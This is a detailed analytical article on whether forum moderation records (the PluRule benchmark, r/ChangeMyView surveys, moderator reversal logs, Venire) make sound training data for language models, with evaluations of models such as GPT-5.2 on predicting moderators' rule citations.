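In December 2020, for example, members of r/santamonica, a subreddit for the Californian city, were arguing about a lawsuit over a hotel redevelopment. One of them pointed out that hotels bring customers and tax revenue. Another replied "You must work for Dell", and called Dell a tax avoider and a "right wing a-hole". The moderator cited a rule against calling people paid shills just because they disagree. GPT-5.2, at the time OpenAI's flagship model, chose "Respect other redditors" and gave the insult as its reason.

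GPT-5.2 misread the comment, since the insult was about Dell, not anyone in the conversation. Its answer is still defensible, because accusing a neighbour of being on somebody's payroll is hardly respectful. A moderator could reasonably have cited either rule, but the benchmark accepts only the rule this moderator cited.

### How the models did

With the full conversation and any images, GPT-5.2 got 57.6% of the answers right. Half of the comments are compliant, so a program that always answered "No rules broken" would get 50%. Several smaller Qwen3-VL models scored between 45% and 52%. GPT-5.2 got 55% from the comment and the rules alone, so the surrounding conversation helped less than one might expect.

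Its accuracy varied a good deal by type of rule:

| Type of rule | GPT-5.2's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Civility | 69% |
| Language | 66% |
| Self-promotion | 63% |
| Evidence for claims | 47% |
| Relevance | 44% |
| Low effort | 43% |

GPT-5.2 named the exact rule for 43% of the violating comments, while the trivial baseline never catches a violation. In the r/santamonica example, which had eight options, a random guess would be right about one time in eight. Kachwala and colleagues describe the overall result as only slightly better than the baseline, which is right about the total but understates how well GPT-5.2 identified violations. When they gave violations double weight, GPT-5.2's score fell to 52.6% and the baseline's fell to 33.3%, so GPT-5.2's lead grew from about 8 points to 19.

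GPT-5.2 would still make a poor moderator, because it wrongly flagged 27% of PluRule's compliant comments as breaking a rule. In a subreddit with 950 acceptable comments, that rate would produce about 260 false alarms. The real number would probably be lower, because PluRule's compliant comments come from discussions in which somebody else had broken a rule, and are likely harder than most to recognize as compliant.

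Kachwala and colleagues suggest that models learn universal standards in training and do poorly on local ones. Rules on civility and self-promotion fit this explanation, since they are the most widespread types and among the easiest for the models. Across all types, though, how widespread a rule was correlated only weakly with how well the models did, and for most of the models the correlation could have been due to chance. A simpler explanation for much of the table may be that an insult is often recognizable from its words, whereas judging relevance requires knowing what a particular community counts as its subject.

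These figures are for models available when the study came out in May 2026. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so GPT-5.2's score of 58% is not a limit on what AI can do.

### What PluRule's labels mean

PluRule's violations are an unusual selection. Only about one in 670 of the moderator comments entered the benchmark, and each had to closely resemble the text of a rule. PluRule also excludes comments that the archive shows as removed or deleted. Moderators who remove comments silently are therefore underrepresented, and so, probably, are the worst offences, which moderators often remove without explanation. PluRule tests whether a model can predict a public reprimand, which is slightly different from predicting a removal.

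Another problem is that the moderators wrote their explanations between 2005 and early 2023, but the rules are the November 2025 versions, and subreddits do rewrite their rules. Van Koevering and colleagues counted 2,691 times that a subreddit changed at least half of its mix of rule types from one archived copy to the next.

The correct answers are probably still fairly reliable, since an old explanation can only match a rule that still exists in similar words. The other options are less reliable because some may be rules that moderators added years after the comment. A model could pick a rule that fits the comment perfectly but did not exist at the time. The check on 100 explanations would not have caught this, because the researchers chose from the same modern lists.

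In PluRule, "compliant" means only that no moderator acted on the comment, and Park and colleagues found that moderators miss most violations. PluRule's compliant comments may include fewer missed violations than other comments left up, because a moderator had visited the same discussion and had a fair chance of seeing them. But when several comments qualified, PluRule favored the one with the lowest vote score, and readers may have downvoted some of these because they broke a rule.

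Despite these problems, the pairs are useful to a trainer. Both comments come from the same discussion, and a moderator publicly objected to one of them, so each could serve as a preference pair with a stated reason.

### What past decisions add

Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, used PluRule to find out whether precedents (earlier decisions on similar comments) help a model apply the rules. They tested two models, Jev and Laya, which take ordinary text as input but return a choice with a probability instead of a written answer. For each comment, a program retrieved up to five of the most similar comments from the same subreddit and the decision on each. The models received the complete list of rules both with and without these precedents.

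| | Rules only | Rules and precedents |
|---|---|---|
| **Jev, six largest subreddits** | 52.7% | 65.1% |
| Violating comments only | 37.1% | 62.3% |
| Compliant comments only | 68.3% | 67.8% |
| **Jev, whole test set** | 48.4% | 53.6% |
| **Laya, six largest subreddits** | 38.1% | 36.7% |
| **Laya, whole test set** | 35.8% | 37.1% |

Jev improved a lot in the six largest subreddits, which include r/changemyview, r/excel and r/tipofmytongue. The gain on the whole test set was smaller, partly because PluRule contains only one pair for 1,128 of its subreddits, so about 40% of the test pairs had no precedents to retrieve. If those pairs gained nothing, the rest gained between eight and nine points on average.

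Laya gained almost nothing from the precedents, so they evidently help only some models. With just two models in the study, we can't say which kinds they help.

Precedents could help in several ways, and Mazzoni and Failla's other conditions separate some of them. One way is by showing which rules moderators cite. When the researchers shortened the list to rules with at least one recorded violation in the subreddit, Jev's accuracy in the six subreddits rose from 52.7% to 59.3% without any precedents. Adding precedents to the shortened list raised accuracy another eight points, to 67.5%, so their benefit was not limited to showing which rules were in use.

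Precedents might also teach a model which of two overlapping rules moderators tend to cite, as with the shill rule and the respect rule in r/santamonica. That would raise its score without making it better at identifying what the community accepts. We can check this by scoring only whether Jev was right about a comment breaking any rule, regardless of which one. On that measure, its accuracy rose from 64.4% to 71.1%, a gain of nearly 7 points, compared with 12 points for the exact answer. So a little over half of the improvement came from distinguishing acceptable comments from unacceptable ones.

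The wording of the rules added surprisingly little once Jev had precedents. In two conditions, Jev could choose only from the rules that appeared in the retrieved precedents. It scored 72.5% without the text of the rules and 71.1% with it, which suggests that the precedents already contained most of what Jev could get from the text. These scores are not comparable with the 65.1% in the table, because a shorter list makes the task easier.

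We should expect this if much of a community's standard is unwritten. In the science question forum imagined earlier, a model given only the rule about citing sources would flag the four unsourced answers that stayed up, and the rule would give it no basis for flagging the joke that a moderator removed. A handful of precedents could correct both mistakes by showing that moderators there tolerate missing sources and remove jokes. Likewise, a rule against "low effort" posts doesn't define how much effort is enough, but five earlier decisions give a rough idea.

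However, a gain from precedents isn't always evidence of a local norm. Mazzoni and Failla ran the same comparison on sentences labelled with 41 of Facebook's hate-speech policies. Facebook applies these across the whole platform, so no local community is involved, yet Jev gained 22 points. The precedents presumably clarified how the labellers told 41 similar categories apart. Written standards may need examples whether they come from a community or a platform.

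### Training a model on past decisions

Researchers can also train a model on past decisions. Samory, Pamfile and colleagues did this in *Asking For It* with ModQ, a pair of small language models that take a comment and a community's full list of rules. One version marks the passage in the list that applies to the comment. The other, ModQ-Select, scores every rule and picks the one with the highest score. When training the first version, the researchers shuffled and renumbered the rules and left one out at random, so that the model could not succeed by memorizing that rule 3 is the one people usually break.

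Part of their data comes from Lemmy, an open-source alternative to Reddit whose moderation logs are public. These logs avoid PluRule's dating problem because they include each community's description at the time of a removal, from which the researchers could recover the rules then in force. They matched 19,016 removed comments to the rule behind each removal. In 80% of cases, they could do this because the moderator had given the rule's number. For comparison, they took 21,518 comments that had stayed up in the same 413 communities.

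ModQ-Select did well on Lemmy, with F1 scores from 0.76 for formatting rules to 0.97 for rules against publishing personal information, averaged over comments that belonged to a category and comments that did not. This test was easier than PluRule because the model only had to identify the right category of rule, and the comments that had stayed up were a random sample, not neighbours of the removed ones.

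NormVio, an older system, receives the comment and the name of the community but no rules. After training on the same Lemmy data, it came within 0.04 of ModQ-Select in every category that both could predict. When a model has enough past decisions from a community, the text of the rules seems to help only a little in predicting what kind of rule a comment broke.

The text of the rules should matter more in a new community, because there are no past decisions to learn from. Samory and colleagues withheld 20 communities from the training data in one test and 20 rules in another. Every model did worse on these. ModQ still outperformed the others in most categories, and its advantage was clearer for the unseen rules, so including the rules did help. But ModQ lost accuracy on the new communities even though it was given their rules. Some of that loss may come from unfamiliar subjects and vocabulary.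 The rest is consistent with Jev's results, in which the list of rules left out much of what moderators base their decisions on.

Precedents can reproduce old inconsistencies and biases, as Mazzoni and Failla warn. If moderators have removed criticism of a product, as they may have in r/halo, a model that follows precedent would learn to do the same. Precedents are also slow to change. When r/cybersecurity adopted its rule about company blogs, every earlier decision on the subject reflected the old practice, so only the text of the new rule showed what the members had just chosen.

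## Do members agree with their moderators? The r/ChangeMyView survey

A model that accurately predicts removals has learned what moderators do, but members may not agree with the moderators' decisions. Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues (2023) tested whether they do in *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView*. They showed members comments that had been reported, asked what should happen to each one, and compared the answers with what the moderators had done.

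When an argument in r/ChangeMyView changes someone's view, they award a "delta", a point that appears next to the successful arguer's username. Moderators enforce five rules for comments:

1. A direct reply to a post must challenge some part of the stated view or ask a clarifying question.
2. Don't be rude or hostile.
3. Don't accuse anyone of arguing in bad faith or of being unwilling to change their view.
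4. Award a delta, with an explanation, if your view has changed, and don't use deltas for anything else, such as sarcasm.
5. Contribute something meaningful. Comments that are only links, jokes or expressions of agreement don't count.

Rule 2 is close to a macro norm. Rules 1, 3 and 4 are more particular to a forum for changing people's minds.

### How the survey worked

Koshy and colleagues collected 441,000 comments between July 28 and October 19, 2021. The moderators gave them access to the private moderation queue and log, so they could see which comments members had reported, usually which rule each report cited, and whether a moderator had removed or approved each comment. Unlike in the studies based on Reddit's public feed, a moderator had approved any reported comment that stayed up.

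In March and April 2022 the researchers sent invitations to 8,376 people who had recently commented in the forum, and 798 completed the survey. Each respondent judged five comments, shown together with the original post and the comment being replied to. The survey covered 1,876 comments, with two members assigned to each. It measured four things:

| Measure | Question | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-awareness | Do members know the rules? | Pick the five real rules from a list that also contained five from other subreddits |
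| Practice-awareness | Do members know how moderators apply the rules? | Predict what the moderators would do with each comment |
| Policy-support | Do members agree with the rules as written? | Rate each rule from 1 to 5 |
| Practice-support | Do members agree with the decisions made under the rules? | Say what they would do with each comment if they were a moderator |

Members judged the comments before they saw the rules, so that the rules' wording would not influence them. At the end, they reviewed the same comments with the rules in front of them and marked any rule that applied.

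### Support for the rules and for the decisions

Members had a fair idea of the rules. On average, 82% of them picked each real rule and 30% picked each decoy, although only 13% got the whole list right. They also liked the rules. Mean support was 4.5 out of 5 for rules 1 and 4, 4.1 for rules 2 and 5, and 3.5 for Rule 3, the ban on accusations of bad faith.

Members were much less supportive of the removals. Moderators had removed 80% of the comments reported under Rule 1, but members predicted removal only 39% of the time and favoured it slightly less often. The gaps were smaller for Rules 2 and 3. Rule 4 was the only exception, because moderators usually warn people about misused deltas before removing anything.

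Members' predictions of what moderators would do correlated strongly with their own preferences (0.89), so they seem to have assumed that moderators would mostly decide as they would. Koshy and colleagues suggest that this may be why the rules have lasted for years without a revolt, since members who underestimate how much moderators remove have less to object to.

A difference in strictness would matter less if members and moderators agreed on which comments were worst. To check this, the researchers estimated how likely members were to favour removing each comment and correlated this with the moderators' decisions. The correlation was about 0.15 for Rule 1, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.27, and about 0.45 for Rule 4, with an interval from 0.31 to 0.59. The other rules fell in between. Moderators were somewhat more likely to remove comments that members wanted removed, but for Rule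 1 the link was very weak.

Members also disagreed with one another, with two members giving directly opposite answers on 30% of the comments. The table below compares members' disagreement with chance, using the counts of paired answers that Koshy and colleagues published. It counts "unsure" as not favouring removal. The last column is the share of pairs that would split if members favoured removal just as often but ignored which comment they were judging. This is 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the share of all answers that favour removal.

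| Rule | Answers favouring removal | Pairs in which only one member favoured removal | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Challenge the view | 36% | 47% | 46% |
| 2. No rudeness | 43% | 41% | 49% |
| 3. No accusations of bad faith | 26% | 34% | 39% |
| 4. Proper use of deltas | 12% | 15% | 21% |
| 5. Contribute meaningfully | 33% | 36% | 44% |

On Rule 1, two members agreed about a comment no more often than chance. With 244 pairs, sampling error could hide some real agreement, but not much. Agreement was a little better on the other rules. Since members hardly agreed about individual comments, the moderators were not defying a clear consensus. A trainer also could not fix the problem by replacing each moderator's decision with one member's vote. It would take many votes per comment to find out what members think as a group, and on Rule 1 they might often be divided.

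### What a perfect imitation of the moderators would learn

Some illustrative numbers, close to those for Rule 1, show what this means for a model. Suppose members report 100 comments. Moderators remove 80 of them, members would remove 35, and the correlation between the two sets of decisions is 0.15. For yes-or-no decisions, these figures determine how many comments both groups would remove:

both remove = 100 × [0.80 × 0.35 + 0.15 × √(0.80 × 0.20 × 0.35 × 0.65)] ≈ 31

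If the groups' decisions were unrelated, they would agree on 28 comments, as the first product, 0.80 × 0.35, shows. The correlation adds about three more.

| | Members would remove | Members would leave up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderators removed | 31 | 49 | 80 |
| Moderators left up | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

Members back 31 of the 80 removals and oppose the other 49. The example assumes members share a single opinion about each comment, which they don't, but it gives the right sense of scale.

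A model that imitated the moderators perfectly would agree with the members on 47 of the 100 comments, compared with 65 for a model that approved everything. Yet the imitating model would score 100% on the usual test of predicting moderators' decisions, and the approve-everything model would score 20%. The imitating model would have learned how the moderators interpret Rule 1 and how strictly they enforce it, but a benchmark built from removals would not show that members disagreed with them.

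Much of the disagreement in this example comes from strictness. Even if all 35 comments that members object to were among the 80 removals, the correlation would reach only about 0.37. Strictness matters a great deal for a program that decides what to remove, but less for preference pairs, which record only which of two comments is better. If a trainer paired a random removed comment with a random approved one and labeled the approved one as better, members would treat both comments alike in 57% of the pairs and agree with the label in about 72% of the rest. That is better than chance, but worse than the six in seven estimated earlier for violations of macro norms.

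### Which comments, and whose answers

These results apply to reported comments, which are contested almost by definition because the author thought the comment was fine to post and at least one reader disagreed. Presumably, neither members nor moderators would want most of the forum's comments removed, so agreement across all 441,000 would be far higher. But a model can learn little about a community's particular standards from easy cases, so reported comments are a reasonable place to look for those standards.

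r/ChangeMyView was also the only forum studied. Koshy and colleagues approached the moderators of 20 large subreddits, most of whom were uncomfortable giving outsiders access to private records, and only this team agreed to everything. Its moderators publish detailed guidelines and explain most of their removals in public. Members of a subreddit whose moderators explain less might understand and support their decisions even less. On the other hand, a small forum with a narrower purpose might have fewer disagreements to begin with.

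Fewer than one in ten of the people invited completed the survey, and all of them were US residents aged 18 to 65. Compared with the people invited, respondents commented less in the forum (a median of 4 comments in the past month against 9), had older accounts, and had fewer comments removed. Koshy and colleagues corrected for this in three steps:

1. They modelled how answers varied with six facts about each respondent, such as account age, number of comments and number of removals. They had these facts for 621 of the 798.
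2. They collected the same facts for 1,270 randomly chosen people among those they had invited.
3. They used the model to predict how that wider group would have answered.

The correction hardly changed the results, but it could only account for differences that the researchers measured. If people who trust moderators were more willing to answer a survey about moderation, adjusting for account age would not correct for that. The invitations also went only to people who comment, which excluded members who only read and anyone who had left because of the moderators, so the true level of agreement could be lower.

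Finally, members may answer a survey by gut reaction. Some of the disagreement among them probably comes from careless answers, which would weaken any correlation with their opinions.

### Authors of removed posts, and a later comparison

An earlier survey covers many more subreddits, but its respondents had a personal stake because their own posts had been removed. In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019) sampled recent posts from randomly chosen subreddits, waited at least three hours, and messaged the people whose posts had been removed. Of the 907 people in the final sample, 60% disagreed that the removal was fair and 24% agreed. Almost three quarters had not suspected that their post would be removed, and 42% learned of the removal from the survey invitation.

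People are poor judges of their own posts, so the 60% doesn't show that the moderators were wrong. But the r/ChangeMyView respondents judged comments written by others, and they too wanted far fewer removals and expected fewer than there were, so bias about one's own posts is unlikely to fully explain the disagreement with moderators.

Among authors who had noticed that the subreddit had rules, those who said they had read them were less likely to call the removal fair, although those who found the rules clear were more likely to. Jhaver and colleagues connect the first result to complaints that rules were vague, or that moderators had removed posts that complied with them. People who had tried to follow the rules may also have felt more wronged. One author, who had knowingly posted a question outside the thread reserved for questions, objected to the rule itself. Another pointed out that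 the removed post had almost 250 upvotes and concluded that everyone in the community had enjoyed it.

Koshy and colleagues expected their study to be hard to repeat because few moderators would share their records, and it seems nobody has replicated it in another subreddit. The closest later comparison comes from the comment sections of AOL, a US news site, where paid professionals make the final decisions. In *Hybrid Moderation in Practice*, Barnoy (2026) analysed the answers of 863 registered users who had judged the same ten comments as the professionals. The comments included apparent threats, hate speech and personal attacks. Users wanted to leave them up in 66% of cases, while the professionals had approved half of the comments.

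Users and professionals agreed 54% of the time, when chance alone would have produced 50%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.09. Ten comments are too few to generalize from, and users saw them without the surrounding conversation. AOL's readers also aren't a community with its own rules. Still, as on r/ChangeMyView, users were more permissive than moderators and agreed with them only loosely.

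Barnoy also asked users for their reasons, which Koshy and colleagues did not. In 35% of the decisions to leave a comment up, users said that it was toxic but not toxic enough to remove. Users wanted to remove the comment in 34% of all cases, but they objected to it in about 57% if we also count the cases where they called it toxic and left it up.

Someone training a language model to write comments needs to know what community members think people shouldn't write. A member can think a comment shouldn't have been written without wanting a moderator to delete it. Some of the r/ChangeMyView respondents may have felt this way. In write-in answers, a few suggested warnings or locked replies instead of removal. Practice-support may therefore understate how far members share the norm behind a removal.

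### Do moderators know better?

Low agreement might be acceptable if moderators understand the rules and the forum's purpose better than members do. Koshy and colleagues warn against treating agreement as the only goal, noting for example that moderators of a fast-growing subreddit may choose to put long-standing members ahead of newcomers.

The history forum r/AskHistorians is an example. *Towards Intersectional Moderation* (2023) recounts that its founder preferred a hands-off approach and the small early community developed its own norm of thorough answers. The good answers attracted a crowd, which brought Holocaust denial and other hateful myths that the informal norm could not keep out. Strict moderation protected what the original members valued. A poll of everyone commenting during that growth might have shown support for looser standards, but adopting them could have destroyed the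 thorough answers that people came for.

A similar argument applies to Rule 1 of r/ChangeMyView. The researchers' example of a violation is a friendly reply from someone who has nothing to disagree with and has felt the same way for a while. One such reply does no harm, and a member who looks at it in isolation may see no reason to remove it. But if hundreds of people replied like that, posters who came for arguments would find agreement instead, and moderators have to consider that cumulative effect. Members rated the rule 4.5 out of 5, so they may also want posters to get arguments, without recognising that this depends on removing such replies.

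Moderators also have to treat comments on all sides of a debate alike. In *Venire* (2024), a paper on a system for reviewing moderation decisions, one of the forum's moderators says the forum only works with consistent moderation that is as neutral as possible about the topic. A member judging a single rude comment about abortion, for example, may be more forgiving if they share its position.

Moderators sometimes overrule members' opinions on purpose. After seeing the survey results, one moderator explained that the team had adopted Rule 3 because so many members did not consider accusations of bad faith rude. The moderators may well be right that such accusations ruin an argument, but a removal under Rule 3 reflects a norm that many members did not hold when moderators introduced it.

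In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022), an experiment with Facebook posts, participants considered decisions by expert panels more legitimate than decisions by juries of users, but whether they agreed with the decision mattered more to them than who had made it. This suggests that members would defer to expert moderators to some extent, but that deference alone would not lead them to accept 49 removals they oppose.

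The r/ChangeMyView survey partly tests the argument from expertise. If members disagree with moderators because they don't know the rules well enough, showing them the rules should bring the two closer. When members reviewed the comments again with the rules in front of them, they said that a rule applied far more often than they had favoured removal, and about as often as moderators had removed comments. Rule 4 was again an exception. But the comments members marked were often not the ones moderators had removed, so the correlation with the moderators' decisions rose only slightly, and the rise could have been due to chance.

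Knowing the rules might therefore explain much of the difference in strictness, although the comparison isn't exact, since a member can think a rule applies and still oppose removal. That knowledge doesn't explain the disagreement about which comments break the rules. Koshy and colleagues infer that the written rules may not have a single clear interpretation.

A defender of the moderators could answer that their expertise comes from detailed guidelines and from having judged thousands of earlier cases, not from the sidebar. Similarly, Jev predicted decisions better from precedents than from the text of the rules. A pilot study for the survey, in which four of the forum's 19 moderators reviewed 134 comments, offers some support for this answer. Pairs of moderators disagreed on 14% of these comments and pairs of members on 28%, although Alipour and colleagues document that moderators sometimes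 reverse one another's decisions.

General experience of moderating does not seem to produce a shared standard. In *PerspectiveMod*, Vecchi, Falk and colleagues (2025) asked five experts, recruited from the r/ChangeMyView team, civic discussion platforms and academia, which of 225 comments needed a moderator to step in. The experts agreed barely more than they would have by chance (kappa = 0.055). Their task was broader than enforcing rules, because stepping in could also mean helping someone improve an argument. But if r/ChangeMyView's moderators do share a standard, they probably acquired it by working together on that forum.

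This version of the defence explains the survey results better, but it weakens the claim that removals record what members endorse. Members have endorsed five short rules, but they can't study the precedents that settle what those rules mean in practice, because Reddit hides the text of removed comments. They also thought moderators were removing about half as many reported comments under Rule 1 as they really were, so even if members have delegated the details to the moderators, it is hard to say they gave informed consent to how that rule works.

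A better test would be to show members the detailed guidelines and a few dozen past decisions with the reasons for them, and then ask about new comments. If members came to agree with the moderators, that would suggest their earlier answers came from inexperience. If they still disagreed, the removals would seem more likely to reflect the moderators' own norm.

A trainer could also treat removals more modestly, as expert advice on how to write for a forum, without claiming that members endorse each one. Some evidence supports this. According to the University of Florida's Warrington College of Business, a study of about 10,000 Reddit users in 40 subreddits found that after a removal, people broke fewer rules and their later posts received more upvotes. The effect was stronger when moderators explained the removal. Since the upvotes came from other users, moderators may have been steering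 people towards posts that readers prefer. The less capable posters may also have given up after a removal, which would raise the average even if nobody learned to write better posts.

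## When moderators overrule each other

Removals are useful as expert advice only if moderators mostly agree. On Reddit, the first moderator to get to a comment usually decides alone, but others on the team can reverse the decision, and the moderation log keeps both actions. Alipour and colleagues studied disagreement within moderation teams using these reversals in 4.3 million log entries from 24 subreddits.

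The researchers treat a comment or post and all the decisions about it as one case. A case is disputed if at least two moderators, human or automated, took opposite actions on it. In the paper's example, AutoModerator removes a comment that matches a word filter, a human moderator approves it, and a second human moderator removes it again. They treat the last action in each case as correct, so this comment counts as correctly removed, even though the two people who read it disagreed.

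### How common disputes are

Disputed cases account for 578,251 of the logged actions, or 13.5%, which the paper describes as one case in seven. But every disputed case contains at least two actions, so there are at most about 289,000 disputed cases, or 8% of the 3.7 million comments in the logs.

Most disputes begin with a bot. The researchers sorted the disputed sequences by who acted first and who acted last:

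| First action | Last action | Share of disputed sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Bot | Human | 87.0% |
| Human | Human | 7.8% |
| Bot | Bot | 4.5% |
| Human | Bot | 0.7% |

In 93% of the bot-to-human sequences, the bot removed the comment and a human then approved it. Alipour and colleagues call this overmoderation by bots. But a human who approves a comment that AutoModerator had held in the moderation queue is completing the normal procedure, not disputing the bot's decision.

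It is harder to say how often humans overrule each other. The paper also reports that cases with only human moderators contain 54% of the actions in disputed cases. This fits the table only if those cases average at least 27 actions each, which seems unlikely. The 87% is therefore better read as a sign that bot-to-human reversals are very common than as a precise share.

The 24 subreddits are also likely to have more disputes than most. They are mostly political or controversial forums that publish their logs, and the researchers included only subreddits with at least 250 disputed cases ending in removal and 250 ending in approval. The researchers identified bots from strings such as "auto" and "bot" in usernames, so they may have misclassified some accounts. They also discarded everything after November 30, 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to avoid any effect of language models on moderation.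 The results therefore describe moderation teams that worked with word filters and without AI assistants.

### What word filters do to the labels

Some of the filters' mistakes are obvious to a human reader. AutoModerator removed a joke by someone who called himself a "europoor" because the word was in a filter for racism. It removed another comment under a ban on transgender topics because "entrenched" contains "tren". If a human moderator restores these comments, the last action gives the right label.

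Mistakes that nobody reverses do more damage to training data. In the political subreddits, AutoModerator removed comments containing "idiot", including one by someone who said they were scrolling through comments "like an idiot". Human moderators rarely disputed these removals. A model trained on these removals could learn to avoid the word instead of the insult, much as the classifiers in *Decoding the Rule Book* flagged harmless mentions of "mod".

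The share of automated decisions depends on the sample and on which actions are counted. Bots took 44% of the actions in the 24 subreddits, but only 24% of the 36,514 actions in *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit*. Both figures include approvals. For removals alone, Reddit reported that automated systems handled 68.6% of the 81 million posts and comments that moderators removed between July and December 2025. A model trained on all of those removals would be trained mostly on the output of other programs. The mix is also changing, since Reddit had tested its AI tool Rules Hub in over 700 communities by August 2026, according to Android Authority.

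A trainer could try to keep only decisions that a human made about a particular comment. Dropping the bots' actions would help, but human actions can be just as indiscriminate, as in the thread-wide reviews that brought almost 40% of the comments into the logs. If a moderator hides a heated thread and restores it the next day, each comment gets a removal and an approval, and perhaps nobody read any of them. The recorded reasons would help identify these cases, but most comments don't have a usable one.

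### What moderators disagree about

Where reasons were available, Alipour and colleagues matched them to the rule types that Fiesler and colleagues had identified. Trolling accounted for almost 10% of disputed cases but only 5% of undisputed ones. Disputed cases also more often involved hate speech (9%), harassment (7%) and brigading (8%), in which a group arrives from another subreddit to sway a discussion. Formatting violations and spam were more common among undisputed cases.

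This makes sense, because a moderator can check a comment's length but has to guess whether its author is trolling. But the figures also include reversals of bots' decisions. Some disputes over hate speech probably arose because a filter matched a slur that the commenter was quoting or using as a joke.

In 11,587 pairs of opposite actions by human moderators, the overruling moderator was on average 51 days more senior (95% interval 37 to 65 days). The paper attributes the difference to a "hierarchy of competence", in which experts correct less experienced colleagues. But junior moderators may instead be reluctant to overrule senior ones. The difference is also small for a group whose start dates range from 2012 to 2025. If moderators settle some disputes by rank, treating the last action as correct favours the opinions of senior moderators, whether or not they are better judges.

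Most disagreement between moderators also goes unrecorded in the logs. A moderator of r/ChangeMyView interviewed for *Venire* said the others on the team are rarely even aware of a decision once someone has made it. Another moderator, from a music subreddit, said their team tries to back one another's decisions even when they disagree. *Venire* cites two audits in which moderators judged comments their subreddit had already dealt with, and their answers differed from the original decisions 26% of the time in one and 28% in the other. The audits covered large discussion forums with strict rules, so the rate may be lower elsewhere. Still, a removal may be undisputed only because no second moderator looked at it.

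### Are disputed cases harder to predict?

Alipour and colleagues drew a balanced sample of 24,000 cases, half of them disputed and half ending in approval. They measured the difficulty of each case with pointwise V-information, which is how much the text of a comment helps a model to predict the final decision:

information = log₂(probability of the decision, given the text) − log₂(probability without the text)

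Without the text, each outcome in this sample has a probability of one half, and log₂(½) is −1. If the text leads the model to give the correct decision a probability of 90%, the score is about 0.85. If the text doesn't help, the score is 0. If the model gives the correct decision a probability of only 9%, the score is about −2.5, which means the text was misleading. One cheerful comment about buying during a slow day at work scored −2.4, because human moderators had disagreed about it and finally removed it.

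Cases in which humans disagreed with each other were harder to predict than undisputed human decisions, while those in which a human had reversed a bot were easier. The paper's general claim that disputed cases are inherently harder therefore applies only to disputes between humans.

Six language models showed much the same pattern. They received the comment and the subreddit's name, description and rules, and had to predict the last action. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for approvals and for removals. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

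| Type of case | Lowest and highest score among the six models |
|---|---|
| Undisputed, humans only | 0.58–0.61 |
| Disputed, at least one bot | 0.56–0.60 |
| Disputed, humans only | 0.39–0.52 |
| Undisputed, at least one bot | 0.38–0.51 |

The last row matters most for training data. Nobody contested these decisions, so they look settled, but the models predicted them as badly as they predicted disputes between humans. One explanation is that many are filter mistakes that nobody caught. Another is that bots often act on things that aren't in the text, such as the age of the author's account. In both cases, the comment is a poor example of what the community rejects.

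The models weren't good at the undisputed human cases either. They weren't given the surrounding conversation, which moderators often check, and the newest date from 2025. Alipour and colleagues suspect that more capable models may not solve the problem. The difficulty scores can't establish that, since they only measure what one fairly small model could learn from the text alone. But if two moderators who know the rules and have read the conversation take opposite actions, even a more capable model's prediction will match one of them and contradict the other.

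Newer models also disagree with each other about how to apply the same policy. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, gave several of them the full moderation policy of the social media platform Bluesky. Two of the models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, usually gave a post the same label and cited similar rules. When they differed, they tended to cite different parts of the policy. For example, Gemma 4 would call a post rude and cite the definition of rudeness, while Qwen 3.5 would call it safe and cite the exceptions.

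### Venire: sending contested cases to a panel

If moderators only notice a fraction of their disagreements, a program could help them find the rest. Venire is a prototype that adds panel votes to Reddit's moderation queue. It works in four steps:

1. A language model learns from past decisions how each moderator tends to judge. Its input is the text of a comment and a code that stands for one moderator, and its output is the probability that this moderator would remove the comment.
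2. For a new comment, the model predicts the decision of every moderator on the team.
3. Venire recommends a panel if it expects the team to fall short of a 70% majority, or if it expects at least 80% of the team to disagree with the moderator who is handling the comment.
4. If that moderator agrees to a panel, the comment stays in the queue until enough colleagues have voted, and the majority decides. Nobody can see how the others voted before voting themselves.

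The researchers first used a set of 107,620 comments, each rated for toxicity by five people. They trained the model on three quarters of the comments and simulated panels on about 16,000 others. One person's rating served as the initial decision. In a panel, a second person voted, and a third broke any tie. The researchers checked how often the result matched the majority of all five raters. Sending about 30% of comments to a panel worked nearly as well as sending all of them.

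The best comments to send for further review were those where the first decision seemed to be a minority view, not the most controversial ones. Suppose 80% of moderators would remove a comment, but the first one to see it approves it. Two more moderators would both vote to remove it, correcting the decision, 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). If moderators were split 52 to 48, two more votes would produce the majority view only 27% of the time, and it is doubtful whether that counts as a correction.

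In a second test, closer to real moderation, 34 paid crowdworkers applied the rudeness rule of r/ChangeMyView to comments from the forum. Each of the 3,280 training comments had one label, as in most moderation logs, while ten people judged each of the 200 test comments. This time Venire had to send about 60% of comments to a panel to get nearly the full benefit.

The model predicted which comments would split the crowdworkers with 62% accuracy, the same accuracy as the crowdworkers' own predictions. The paper's precision and recall figures imply that about 39% of the comments split the raters, so always predicting agreement would have been right about 61% of the time. The model's AUROC of 0.63 was somewhat better than the 0.5 expected by chance, but single labels seem to be a weak basis for predicting disagreement. In real logs, moderators also choose which cases to handle, so the model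 rarely learns how a moderator would judge the kinds of cases that moderator avoids.

Six moderators tried Venire on real comments from r/ChangeMyView, and most found its predictions useful for deciding when to ask for a panel. None used it to run their own subreddit. In earlier interviews, one moderator doubted that building consensus was worth the effort for volunteers with jobs and children.

A model can evidently be confident about a comment that divides people, so sending comments to a panel only when an ordinary classifier is unsure may miss some of these. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) compared model uncertainty with rater disagreement on 142,658 comments that several people had rated for toxicity. A commercial model's uncertainty was no better than chance at finding the quarter of comments that raters disagreed about most, with an AUROC of 0.46. Prompting the model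 separately about six traits, such as insults and threats, and averaging its uncertainty over the answers raised this to 0.75. The advantage was much smaller on another sample, and classifiers built specifically for toxicity didn't need the extra questions.

### Slashdot's second layer of judgment

Slashdot, a technology news site, had its users check one another's moderation two decades earlier. Users with a good record received five points at a time to raise or lower the scores of comments. They gave a reason for each change, such as "Insightful" or "Troll". Other users, called meta-moderators, rated these decisions as fair or unfair. All but the newest 7.5% of accounts could take part, according to Slashdot's *Moderation and Metamoderation*.

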